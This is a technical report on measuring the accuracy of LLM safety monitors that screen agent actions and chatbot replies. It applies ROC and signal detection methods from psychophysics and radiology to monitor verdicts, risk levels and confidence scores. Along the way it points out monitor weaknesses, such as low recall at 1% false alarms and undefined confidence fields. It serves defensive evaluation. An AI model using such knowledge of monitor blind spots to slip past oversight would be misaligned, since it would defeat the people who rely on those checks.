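# Evaluating LLM safety monitors with confidence-rating ROC methods from psychophysics

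## What does an LLM safety monitor report, and how is its accuracy described?

An LLM safety monitor is a language model that judges whether a request, a reply or an action by an AI agent is harmful. Developers place monitors between a user and a chatbot, or between an agent and its tools, and use the output to decide whether to let a case through, stop it, or send it to a person. Some monitors are general-purpose models working from a prompt, and others are guard models trained specifically for this task. A monitor may return a category such as "allow" or "block", a number, or both. Whoever runs the monitor has to turn its output into a rule for what to stop, so it matters in practice whether the category or the number better separates harmful from harmless cases.

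The methods for describing a monitor's accuracy come from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1940s and 1950s and psychologists soon adopted to study perception. Radiologists later used the same methods to compare ways of reading medical images, and memory researchers used them to compare police line-up procedures.

### One call to a monitor

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before an AI agent runs it. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a language model, the "judge", handles the ambiguous ones. One example is a command that fetches a status page from an internal server. The command may be a routine health check, or an attacker may be using the agent to reach a machine that outsiders cannot access.

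The judge receives the type of action, the tool, a description, the content of the command and its parameters. Yang's prompt has it consider five dimensions (data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep and reversibility) and answer in one reply with a fixed format. Apart from a short explanation and the ratings on the five dimensions, that reply contains:

- a risk level: none, low, medium, high or critical;
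- a verdict: allow, warn, block or review;
- a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0.

Under "allow" and "warn" the action goes ahead. "Block" stops it, and "review" passes it to a person or to a second policy.

The prompt gives the range of the confidence field but doesn't define it. If the judge returns "allow" with 0.9, this most naturally means that "allow" has a 90% chance of being right, so harm is unlikely. But a model could also use the field for its confidence that the action is dangerous, and would then return 0.1 for the same case. Anyone setting a threshold on this field would need to know which meaning the model used, and they can't tell from the reply.

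AgentTrust avoids the problem by leaving out the judge's confidence. Yang's algorithm merges only the judge's verdict and risk level into the final report, keeping the more severe result, and takes the reported confidence from a fixed table. The value is 0.97 for a detected multi-step attack, 0.95 if both a risk pattern and a policy rule matched, 0.80 if only one of them did, and 0.60 if nothing matched. An action that triggers nothing therefore gets an "allow" with the lowest confidence. Because the values rise with the evidence of danger, they are closer to a harm score than to a rating of confidence in the verdict.

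### Four signals

The invented values below illustrate four separate signals for a monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" about the status-page command.

| Signal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The category the monitor reports | "safe" |
| Stated probability | The chance of harm, which the monitor writes out as text | 0.20 |
| Confidence in the verdict | The monitor's rating of how likely its own verdict is to be right | 0.80 |
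| Token probability | The probability the model assigns to the verdict word itself | 0.38 for "unsafe" |

With two verdicts, a monitor's confidence in its verdict should determine its estimated probability of harm. For example, 80% confidence in "safe" implies a 20% chance of harm. A model's two ratings may still be inconsistent. With four verdicts, confidence can't be converted to a probability of harm, because 80% confidence in "warn" doesn't imply any particular chance of harm.

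Token probability works differently from the rest, because the model never writes it down. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software can read those probabilities directly. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, build a guard model on this. Its first token is always "safe" or "unsafe", and the harm score compares the model's raw scores *s* for the two words:

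p(unsafe) = exp(s_unsafe) / [exp(s_safe) + exp(s_unsafe)]

The system flags the case if p(unsafe) reaches a threshold, which Wang and Li suggest setting at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If "unsafe" scores half a point below "safe", p(unsafe) is about 0.38. The system would then flag the case at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5, even though "safe" is the more likely word in both cases.

Wang and Li also argue that a competing model, Qwen3Guard, does not permit this kind of adjustment because it writes its result as structured text, beginning "Safety: Safe". That claim seems too strong, because Qwen3Guard's weights are public and a user can read the probabilities it assigns to the word after "Safety:" instead of those for the first token.

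A closed API is another matter. The first three signals are ordinary text, so any service that returns the monitor's reply returns them too. Token probabilities reach the user only if the provider passes them on, and providers often do not:

- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers one of the ways to call Claude models, lists the request for token probabilities ("logprobs") as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty.
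- Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on the Azure cloud, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, lists logprobs as unsupported.
- On OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series.
- In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted token probabilities as a confidence signal for classification could get them with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after also enforcing a fixed reply format. A monitor like Yang's judge needs such a format.

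The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, no longer allow reasoning to be switched off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. If token probabilities are still available only with reasoning off, a monitor running on either model cannot report one.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a closed service, returns a true-or-false flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. This report therefore classes it as a harm score, not as confidence in the verdict.

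### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure any of these signals, a tester needs cases whose true status is known. For a monitor that either flags a case or lets it through, there are four outcomes:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − H. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported miss and false-alarm rates for 22 models on 3,010 samples, in which each piece of misbehavior has a benign counterpart for the same task. Across most of the models, fewer misses went with more false alarms.

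That pattern makes the models hard to rank, because a monitor that misses less and raises more false alarms than another may simply flag more of everything, without being better at recognizing misbehavior. If a monitor has several verdicts, its miss and false-alarm rates also depend on which verdicts count as flags. For example, counting "warn" and "review" along with "block" gives different rates than counting "block" alone.

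### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a monitor tells harmful cases from harmless ones and how readily it flags a case. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the monitor. Harmful cases produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two distributions overlap. The monitor flags every case whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Because of the overlap, no threshold eliminates both false alarms and misses. Raising the threshold turns some false alarms into correct rejections, but it also turns some hits into misses.

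In the standard equal-variance version, both distributions are normal curves with the same standard deviation. Two quantities then describe the monitor:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.85) ≈ 1.04. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the monitor flags readily.

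The formulas follow from the picture if the harmless average is set at 0, the harmful average at d′ and the threshold at t. The share of harmless cases above t gives z(FA) = −t, and the share of harmful cases above t gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives t − d′/2, how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages.

Take a monitor that flags 85% of harmful and 15% of harmless cases. Then d′ = 1.04 − (−1.04) ≈ 2.07 and c = −½ (1.04 − 1.04) = 0. The threshold sits exactly halfway. If the operator moves it and changes nothing else, the model predicts these rates:

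| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 2.07 | −0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 2.07 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.07 | 1.29 |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, accuracy would fall from 85% in the second row to about 70% in the last. A reader who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the monitor had become worse, although its discrimination has not changed.

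Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the same two formulas to refusals by 13 language models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. A model that refuses a request is not a monitor, but the arithmetic is the same. The log-linear correction they use also applies to monitors. If a monitor flags every harmful case in a test, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The correction adds half a case to the number of flags and one case to the total, in both the harmful and the harmless group, so 50 flags out of 50 become 50.5 out of 51, or 0.99.

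The equal-variance assumption may not hold. When harm takes many forms, evidence could plausibly vary more among harmful cases than among harmless ones. If it does, d′ computed this way changes with the threshold. A single pair of rates is not enough to detect this change, because some value of d′ fits any single pair exactly.

### ROC curves, AUC and recall at 1% false alarms

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The rows of the last table are four points on one ROC curve. A monitor that guesses produces the diagonal, where H equals FA, and a better monitor produces a curve that bends further toward the top left corner. Numerical scores give a curve directly because any value can serve as the threshold, while graded answers such as risk levels give a curve with fewer points.

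The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the equal-variance model, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the monitor described earlier has an AUC of about 0.93.

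AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. Consider an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, the monitor raises about 1,500 false alarms a day, and reviewers will soon stop reading them. The operator of this agent needs to know the monitor's recall at 1% false alarms, which is the share of harmful cases it catches if it may flag at most 1% of harmless ones. There would then be about 100 false alarms a day, and the example monitor would catch only 40% of the harmful actions, even though its AUC is 0.93. Estimating this recall takes a large set of harmless cases. With 200 of them, 1% is two cases, and the result depends heavily on which two those happen to be.

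### Calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a monitor halved every probability it stated. A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often cases are actually harmful. For example, about 30% of the cases to which it assigns a 30% chance of harm should be harmful.

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Take 1,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, and two monitors:

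| | States for each harmful case | States for each harmless case | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.10 | 0.10 | Perfect | 0.5 |
| Monitor B | 0.98 | 0.90 | Very poor | 1.0 |

Monitor A gives every case a 10% chance of harm, and 10% of the cases are harmful. Its estimates match the actual rate but are useless for deciding which cases to stop. Monitor B gives 900 harmless cases a 90% chance of harm, which is badly wrong, but a threshold of 0.95 separates them from the harmful cases without error. An operator with labeled examples can correct monitor B's scores by mapping them to more accurate ones, but this doesn't help with monitor A because it gives every case the same score.

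Calibration also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful. If monitor A moves to a service where 1% of cases are harmful, its constant 10% is ten times too high. The hit rate and false-alarm rate at a given threshold do not depend on prevalence, provided that the harmful and harmless cases stay similar, but they can change when the provider updates the model. OpenAI warns users of its moderation endpoint that policies relying on the category scores may need recalibration over time.

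### Is the finer report the better one?

A two-way verdict gives a single point on the ROC plot, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has no threshold to adjust. However, the verdict is the decision itself, and it is the output guard-model developers usually train for. A stated probability can give the operator a choice of thresholds, but this helps only if the probabilities put cases with the same verdict in a useful order. A monitor that writes 0.9 whenever it would say "block" and 0.1 whenever it would say "allow" adds no information to its verdict. A monitor that spreads its answers over many values may still add little except noise.

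In 300 test scenarios, Yang found that AgentTrust gave 9 wrong verdicts and 73 wrong risk levels. About 35 of the 73 errors confused "high" with "critical", which doesn't change the verdict and which Yang considers a subjective distinction even for humans. This is a small example, most of AgentTrust's decisions come from rules, and Yang alone assigned the labels.

A fair comparison between a monitor's verdicts and its stated probabilities must hold the false-alarm rate fixed. If the verdicts catch 85% of harmful cases at 15% false alarms, the tester sets the threshold on the probabilities so that they also flag 15% of harmless cases, then compares the hit rates. If the probabilities catch only 80% of harmful cases, the verdict is the better signal at that false-alarm rate, even though the probabilities can also be used at other thresholds. A separate test, type-2 analysis, measures whether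 confidence in the verdict is higher when the verdict is right. The evidence comes from studies of guard models, LLM judges and question answering, and results from one setting may not hold in another.

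## How do graded answers become an ROC curve?

A two-way verdict gives only one point on the ROC plot. If a monitor has three or more ordered answers, a tester can compute several pairs of rates from the same replies, and each pair is a point on the curve. Psychologists call this the rating method. It works the same way for verdicts, risk levels and stated probabilities:

1. Order the categories from most to least suspicious.
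2. Count only the most suspicious category as a flag, and compute the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
3. Add the next category to the flags, compute both rates again, and continue down the list.
4. Plot the pairs, one point for each boundary between categories.

Onyper et al. (2010) describe these steps for a seven-point scale in memory research. At first only a "7" counts as a yes, then a "6" or a "7", and so on, so the seven categories produce six points on the ROC curve.

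The method treats each boundary between ratings as a threshold that the rater could have used for a yes-or-no answer. James Egan, Arthur Schulman and Gordon Greenberg tested this in 1959 with listeners detecting a tone in noise, and found that ratings and yes-or-no answers gave much the same curve. David Green and John Swets set out the method in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In 1969, Donald Dorfman and Edward Alf published a maximum-likelihood procedure for fitting a curve to ratings.

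The older way to get several points is to change the instructions and run the test again. Mickes et al. (2017) compared this method with confidence ratings for police line-ups. In theory, stricter and looser instructions to eyewitnesses trace the same ROC curve as ratings collected under a single instruction. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the instruction method for refusals. Each family of system prompts gave one point per model, and they drew an equal-variance curve using the average d′. This method needs a new run for every point, while ratings provide all the points in one run. A new prompt may also change how well the model discriminates.

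### A worked example

Suppose a monitor judges 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases:

| Verdict | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 120 | 30 |
| Warn | 50 | 120 |
| Allow | 30 | 850 |

If only "block" counts as a flag, the hit rate is 120/200 = 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 30/1,000 = 0.03. If "warn" counts too, the rates are 170/200 = 0.85 and 150/1,000 = 0.15. With the false-alarm rate first, the two points are (0.03, 0.60) and (0.15, 0.85). Counting "allow" as well would flag everything, so every monitor's curve ends at (1, 1).

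The simplest way to get an area is to join the points with straight lines, starting at (0, 0), and add up the three pieces:

0.03 × 0.60/2 + 0.12 × (0.60 + 0.85)/2 + 0.85 × (0.85 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.88

The area under the ROC curve can also be found by pairing every harmful case with every harmless one. The harmful case gets the more severe verdict in 79.5% of pairs, and the verdicts tie in 17.6%. Counting each tie as half gives the same area, 0.88.

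If the evidence is assumed to be normally distributed, a smooth curve through the same two points has an area of about 0.93. The straight lines run below it because they treat cases with the same verdict as indistinguishable, while the smooth curve assumes that the evidence differed among those cases.

This matters even more for an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms. At that rate, the smooth curve predicts a hit rate of 0.44, while the straight line gives 0.20. With only the three verdicts, the operator can reach only 0.20, by stopping a random third of the "block" cases. Reaching 0.44 would require a signal that ranks the "block" cases among themselves.

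### Fitting the smooth curve

The smooth curve comes from the unequal-variance model. Evidence for harmless cases has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while evidence for harmful cases has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. For a threshold t, the two rates are

FA = Φ(−t) and H = Φ((μ − t)/σ).

Applying z to both and eliminating t gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA).

A plot of z(H) against z(FA), known as a z-ROC, is therefore a straight line if the model holds. Its slope, s = 1/σ, is the standard deviation of the harmless evidence divided by that of the harmful evidence. A slope below 1 means the evidence varies more among harmful cases than among harmless ones.

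In the example, the two points become (−1.88, 0.25) and (−1.04, 1.04). The slope is 0.783/0.844 ≈ 0.93 and the line crosses the vertical axis at 2.00, so σ ≈ 1.08 and μ ≈ 2.15. The fitted area follows from the intercept and the slope:

AUC = Φ(2.00/√(1 + 0.93²)) ≈ Φ(1.46) ≈ 0.93

With this many cases, a slope of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the two variances could well be equal even though the slope is below 1. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* found a median slope of 0.86 for people in a detection experiment. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that slopes can be much lower for language models answering factual questions.

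When the variances differ, d′ changes with the threshold, and researchers use a related measure:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

d_a is the distance between the two averages, divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals d′ if s = 1. Both points in the example give a d_a of 2.07. The ordinary d′ is 2.13 at the stricter point and 2.07 at the other, which would make the monitor look slightly better when it flags less. Cacioli's paper gives the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(FA). That version gives 2.19 at the stricter point and 2.07 at the other, so it does not stay constant along the curve.

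The distortion can be much larger than in this example. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analyzed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a target. The standard deviation of the evidence averaged 1.52 times as large with a target present as without one. The average d′ was 1.85, while the average d_a from confidence ratings was 1.43. The overestimate was greater for people who seldom said yes. d′ can also be too low, and someone with a true d_a of 0.39 can show a d′ of zero by saying yes often enough.

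Two ROC points are enough to estimate σ but not to test the model. Three possible verdicts give four free proportions, two for harmful cases and two for harmless ones. The model also has four parameters (μ, σ and the two thresholds), so it fits the data exactly whether or not the evidence is normally distributed. Testing for normality requires at least four possible verdicts.

With four or more, the points will rarely lie exactly on a line. Ordinary regression is a poor way to fit them, because both coordinates contain sampling error and neighboring points share most of their cases. Dorfman and Alf's method works with the category counts instead. For any choice of parameters the model gives the probability of each category. The probability of "warn" for a harmful case, for example, is the area under the harmful distribution between the two thresholds. The fitting program then looks for the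 parameters that maximize

Σ (number of cases in the category) × log(probability of the category),

summed over all categories for harmful and harmless cases.

Numerical scores must be sorted into bins for this procedure, and the choice of bins can affect the result. Cacioli used 20 bins of equal width, then repeated the analysis with bins holding equal numbers of cases. For one of the three models, Mistral-7B, d_a differed by 0.45 on average between the two versions because some of the equal-width bins held very few cases. The AUC calculated by joining the ROC points with straight lines barely changed.

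Empty categories also cause problems. If the monitor in the example had blocked no harmless cases and warned on 150, the first false-alarm rate would be 0 and its z value infinite. The log-linear correction also works at every boundary of a rating scale, so the point can be plotted, but the slope then depends on the number of harmless cases. With 1,000 harmless cases, the corrected rate is 0.5/1,001 and the z-ROC slope is 0.34. With 200 harmless cases divided in the same proportions, the slope would be 0.44. Merging "block" with "warn" or collecting more harmless cases makes more sense here than interpreting the slope.

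Critics also object that much of the area under a fitted curve can lie where there are no data. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, used data from radiologists reading colon scans with computer assistance. The radiologists' confidence scores clustered at two separate levels, far from a normal distribution, so the fitted curves extended far beyond the data, and the AUC changed with the fitting method. The worked example has the same weakness. It has no point between false-alarm rates of 0.15 and 1, yet about four-fifths of the difference between the areas of 0.88 and 0.93 comes from that range, where an operator would never set the threshold.

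### The same evidence in coarser and finer reports

If the monitor reports only "flag" or "let through", the ROC curve has a single point, and the area under the straight lines through it is (1 + H − FA)/2. This area is 0.785 if only the "block" cases become flags, and 0.85 if the "warn" cases do too. Both are lower than the 0.88 from the graded answers, even though the underlying evidence is the same.

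A finer report raises the figure. One way to get it is to ask for confidence along with the verdict. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, a study of how people judge logical arguments, combined a valid-or-invalid answer with three levels of confidence to make a six-point scale. For a monitor with two verdicts, the scale runs from "unsafe" with high confidence down to "safe" with high confidence. The order of the confidence levels reverses in the lower half, because more confidence in "safe" means less suspicion. The invented counts below follow the fitted curve from the worked example, with every "block" and "warn" case now "unsafe":

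| Rating | Verdict and confidence | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Point (FA, H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Unsafe, high | 87 | 10 | (0.01, 0.44) |
| 5 | Unsafe, medium | 33 | 20 | (0.03, 0.60) |
| 4 | Unsafe, low | 50 | 120 | (0.15, 0.85) |
| 3 | Safe, low | 20 | 200 | (0.35, 0.95) |
| 2 | Safe, medium | 8 | 300 | (0.65, 0.99) |
| 1 | Safe, high | 2 | 350 | (1, 1) |

The straight-line area is now 0.92, up from 0.85 and close to the smooth curve's 0.93. The increase depends on the confidence levels carrying information. If the monitor chose them at random within each verdict, the extra points would fall on the straight lines on either side of (0.15, 0.85), and the area would stay at 0.85.

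The area under the curve also depends on what the confidence field means, which Yang's prompt left undefined. If a monitor used it for the probability of harm and the tester read it as confidence in the verdict, the three "safe" rows would be in reverse order and the area would drop from 0.92 to 0.85. The six-point scale is hard to extend to three verdicts, because a low-confidence "warn" might mean the monitor nearly chose "allow" or nearly chose "block", and these belong at opposite ends of the "warn" range.

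The coarser report therefore gets a lower raw AUC even if the underlying evidence is identical. If a monitor's probabilities have an AUC of 0.92 and its verdicts have an AUC of 0.85, the difference alone doesn't show that the probabilities contain better information about harm.

One remedy is to compare fitted areas. *ROC curves and the areas under them for dichotomized tests* gives equations for estimating the whole area from a single pair of rates, assuming normal or logistic distributions. In the example, the equal-variance formula gives about 0.93 from either point, so the penalty disappears. However, this estimate is reliable only if the assumed distributions fit the data. *Contrasting two frameworks for ROC analysis of ordinal ratings* (Barlow, Morris and Pepe, 2010) discusses regression models for the curve, which can compare a test with a few ordered categories to one with a continuous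 result.

Comparing hit rates at the same false-alarm rate requires less modeling. *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* reports this comparison for nine radiologists, who read 155 examinations and gave both a recall-or-not verdict and a rating from 0 to 100. Each radiologist's verdicts gave a single point, and the researchers measured the vertical distance between that point and the ROC curve from the same radiologist's ratings. The same measurement would work for a monitor that returns a verdict and a probability.

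### Comparing two reports on the same cases

Any difference in AUC between two reports needs a confidence interval that accounts for both reports covering the same cases. A harmful request in unusual wording may make both the verdict and the stated probability wrong, so the errors in the two AUCs tend to be correlated. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.014, the standard error of the difference is 0.020 when the errors are independent, but only 0.009 when their correlation is 0.8. A difference of 0.02 would be just significant in the second case but not in the first.

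The paired bootstrap handles this by resampling cases. A program draws 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases at random, with replacement, and keeps both reports for each case it draws. It computes the two areas and their difference, then repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The same program can produce an interval for the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, or for d_a.

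The DeLong test, which Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, gets a standard error for straight-line areas without resampling. Each harmful case receives a score for the share of harmless cases it outranks, with ties counting half. In the worked example that is 0.985 for a "block", 0.91 for a "warn" and 0.425 for an "allow". Each harmless case receives a similar score for the share of harmful cases that outrank it. The variance of the area is the variance of the first set of scores divided by 200, plus the variance of the second set divided by 1,000:

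0.000190 + 0.000015 ≈ 0.000205

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.014, so the 95% interval for the area runs from 0.85 to 0.91. Over 90% of the variance comes from the 200 harmful cases, so collecting more harmless ones would hardly narrow the interval. The test for comparing two reports subtracts each case's score under one report from its score under the other and applies the same formula to the differences.

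Medical researchers often use the bootstrap and the DeLong test together. *Comparison of volumetric and 2D-based response methods*, a study of brain tumors in children, compared three ways of measuring the same 65 follow-up images. It computed intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples, drawn separately within each class, and used the DeLong test for the differences in AUC.

Neither method removes the penalty for coarseness. In a DeLong test comparing one monitor's three verdicts with the same verdicts after "warn" and "block" are merged, the areas under the curve differ by 0.032, which is eight times the standard error of 0.004.

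### Are verdicts a rating scale?

Radiologists have argued for decades about rating scales, including how many categories an observer needs. Wagner et al. (2001), in *Continuous versus categorical data for ROC analysis*, simulated studies in which readers rated images on a nearly continuous scale or in five categories. With a single reader, using five categories could make the ROC measurements much less precise, though having several readers could reduce this loss. A test of one monitor resembles a study with one reader, so the single-reader result is probably the relevant one.

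The second argument was about BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which radiologists already used in the clinic to sort mammograms into numbered categories. Researchers had started to estimate ROC curves from these categories. In *BI-RADS Data Should Not Be Used to Estimate ROC Curves*, Jiang and Metz (2010) made hypothetical changes to the results of a recent study and concluded that BI-RADS data could not be relied on to estimate ROC curves in screening. They called for a way to record diagnostic confidence on a true ordinal scale.

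Mammography categories don't consistently rank suspicion of cancer. In the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results*, category 3 means a likelihood of cancer of up to 2% and a follow-up after six months, and category 4 means a higher likelihood and a possible biopsy. But categories 1 and 2 both mean no evidence of cancer, so the boundary between them has little to do with suspicion. Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images. It has no likelihood attached, so it isn't obvious where it belongs in the order.

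Radiologists also differ in which categories they use. In *Rating scales for observer performance studies* (Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz, 2010), eight radiologists read 300 screening mammograms, 66 of them with cancer, and reported both a BI-RADS category and a confidence rating from 1 to 9. Two of the eight used only BI-RADS categories 0, 1 and 2, and three others used categories 3, 4 and 5 sparingly. The confidence intervals were substantially narrower for the nine-point scale, but the two scales still gave similar AUCs. That similarity makes the objection look less serious for the average AUC than the title of Jiang and Metz's article suggests, although a similar average across eight readers does not guarantee a reliable curve for any one of them.

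"Allow", "warn" and "block" are also actions, so part of the objection applies to them, but they at least have a clear order of severity. AgentTrust's fourth verdict, "review", is closer to category 0 because it defers the decision, perhaps because the monitor is unsure or the stakes are high. Excluding the "review" cases would remove many of the hardest ones and make the monitor look better than it is. Metz's *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* describes generalized versions of the method for more than two decision alternatives, but a plain ROC curve requires ranking "review" among the other verdicts.

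Even without "review", a more severe action need not mean a higher chance of harm. A sensible monitor might block a command with a 5% chance of deleting a company's database, but only warn about a reply with a 60% chance of being mildly offensive. Its verdicts then depend on both the probability and the severity of harm. If it blocks some kinds of cases at a lower probability than others, a single ROC curve for all cases will understate its discrimination. Suppose its threshold gives the point (0.03, 0.60) for half of the cases and (0.15, 0.85) for the other half. The pooled point would be (0.09, 0.725), although the curve through both original points has a hit rate of 0.77 at the same false-alarm rate.

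A tester can check the order of the verdicts on labeled cases by dividing each verdict's share of the harmful cases by its share of the harmless ones. In the worked example, this ratio is 20 for "block", about 2 for "warn" and 0.18 for "allow". The ratios are the slopes of the three straight lines in the ROC plot, and they should fall from the most severe verdict to the least. If "warn" had a higher ratio than "block", the order would be wrong for detecting harm. The tester can also use these ratios to help place "review" in the order, but should choose its place on one set of cases and measure the AUC on another, because choosing the best order on the test data inflates the AUC.

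The better solution is to have the monitor rate suspicion and recommend an action separately. According to AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management*, a later edition of BI-RADS moved in this direction by allowing a radiologist to call a finding "probably benign" and still recommend a biopsy. *Estimating screening mammography receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves* describes observer studies in which readers rate the likelihood of malignancy. It also notes that at least 90% of screening cases would fall into BI-RADS categories 1 and 2, which leaves few distinctions among them. A monitor that allows nearly everything would have the same problem. Yang's judge already returns a risk level alongside its verdict, and the risk level is the more natural scale for an ROC curve. The verdict can appear as a separate point on the same plot.

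### When the rating curve changes shape

The rating method assumes that a rater who becomes more willing to say yes moves along a fixed curve. Trisha Van Zandt tested this in 2000 with memory experiments. People studied lists of words and then rated, on a six-point scale, how sure they were that each word in a test had been on the list. In one experiment, the number of studied words varied from 8 to 32 out of 40. In another, the points for recognizing an old word and for rejecting a new one varied. The rating curves changed shape with the participants' bias toward saying "old". They should have coincided, because both changes should have affected only that bias.

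The bias may have affected the evidence itself, which would undermine the separation of discrimination from criterion. A less drastic explanation is that people use confidence levels inconsistently. If the boundaries between confidence levels shift from trial to trial more than the boundary between yes and no does, the confidence points fall below the true curve while the verdict point stays close to it. The curve then has a peak at the verdict point, and the peak moves when the bias changes, so curves from two conditions can cross even though the evidence is the same in both.

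Some theories of memory hold that a person either remembers a word or doesn't. These theories predict a straight ROC for yes-or-no answers. Malmberg (2002) showed in *On the Form of ROCs Constructed From Confidence Ratings* that for ratings they can predict either a straight or a curved ROC, depending on how people choose among the confidence levels. A curved ROC from ratings is therefore weak evidence that the underlying information is graded.

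The same could happen with a monitor. A prompt to block only when certain may change how the monitor uses its confidence levels as well as how often it blocks, so a rating curve from the old prompt could mispredict the hit rate under the new one. A tester can check by running the same cases under a strict and a lenient prompt, then plotting both rating curves and marking each prompt's verdict point. If the verdict points lie on a common smooth curve and the confidence points fall below it, the confidence ratings are probably the source of the discrepancy, and an AUC from those ratings would understate how well the verdicts separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

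## How many levels of a scale do models use?

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible ratings, so an operator could set a threshold in 100 places. Language models use far fewer of these ratings. Little of the evidence for this comes from safety monitors. Most comes from models that rated their confidence in their own answers to classification tasks and quiz questions, and from LLM judges that graded texts.

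In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B classified 872 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. On three larger datasets it used 11 or 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were just as concentrated, and switching on reasoning made little difference for either model.

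With so few values, the thresholds are far apart. On the movie reviews, discarding the 205 least confident labels leaves an accuracy of 97.9%. The next threshold discards 345 and leaves 98.7%, so reaching 98% requires discarding 140 more labels.

Newer and larger models spread their ratings somewhat more. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, math problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used 15 to 28 different values, but its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and only 79% of those answers were right.

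Small models are at the other extreme. In a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of the usable ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Cacioli classed the ratings of all seven as invalid because more than 95% of them fell on the same side of 50. That criterion is strict for ratings whose useful range may lie between 90 and 100. The ratings still ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.68.

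Cacioli also tried ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, and the other two gave a usable reply less than a third of the time. But Cacioli's prompt had the models rate how likely "the answer above" was to be correct without telling them to answer the question first, so the failure is probably due more to this prompt than to verbal scales.

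### Ties can reverse a ranking of methods

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence measures by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the remaining cases as an operator discards more of the least confident ones. For one measure, consistency sampling, they asked the model the same question four times and used the share of replies that agreed as the confidence score.

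Consistency sampling ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when the points of the curve were joined by straight lines, but last, with 0.683, when they were joined by steps, which count only the accuracy that some threshold reaches. Token probability has almost no ties, so its area was 0.723 either way.

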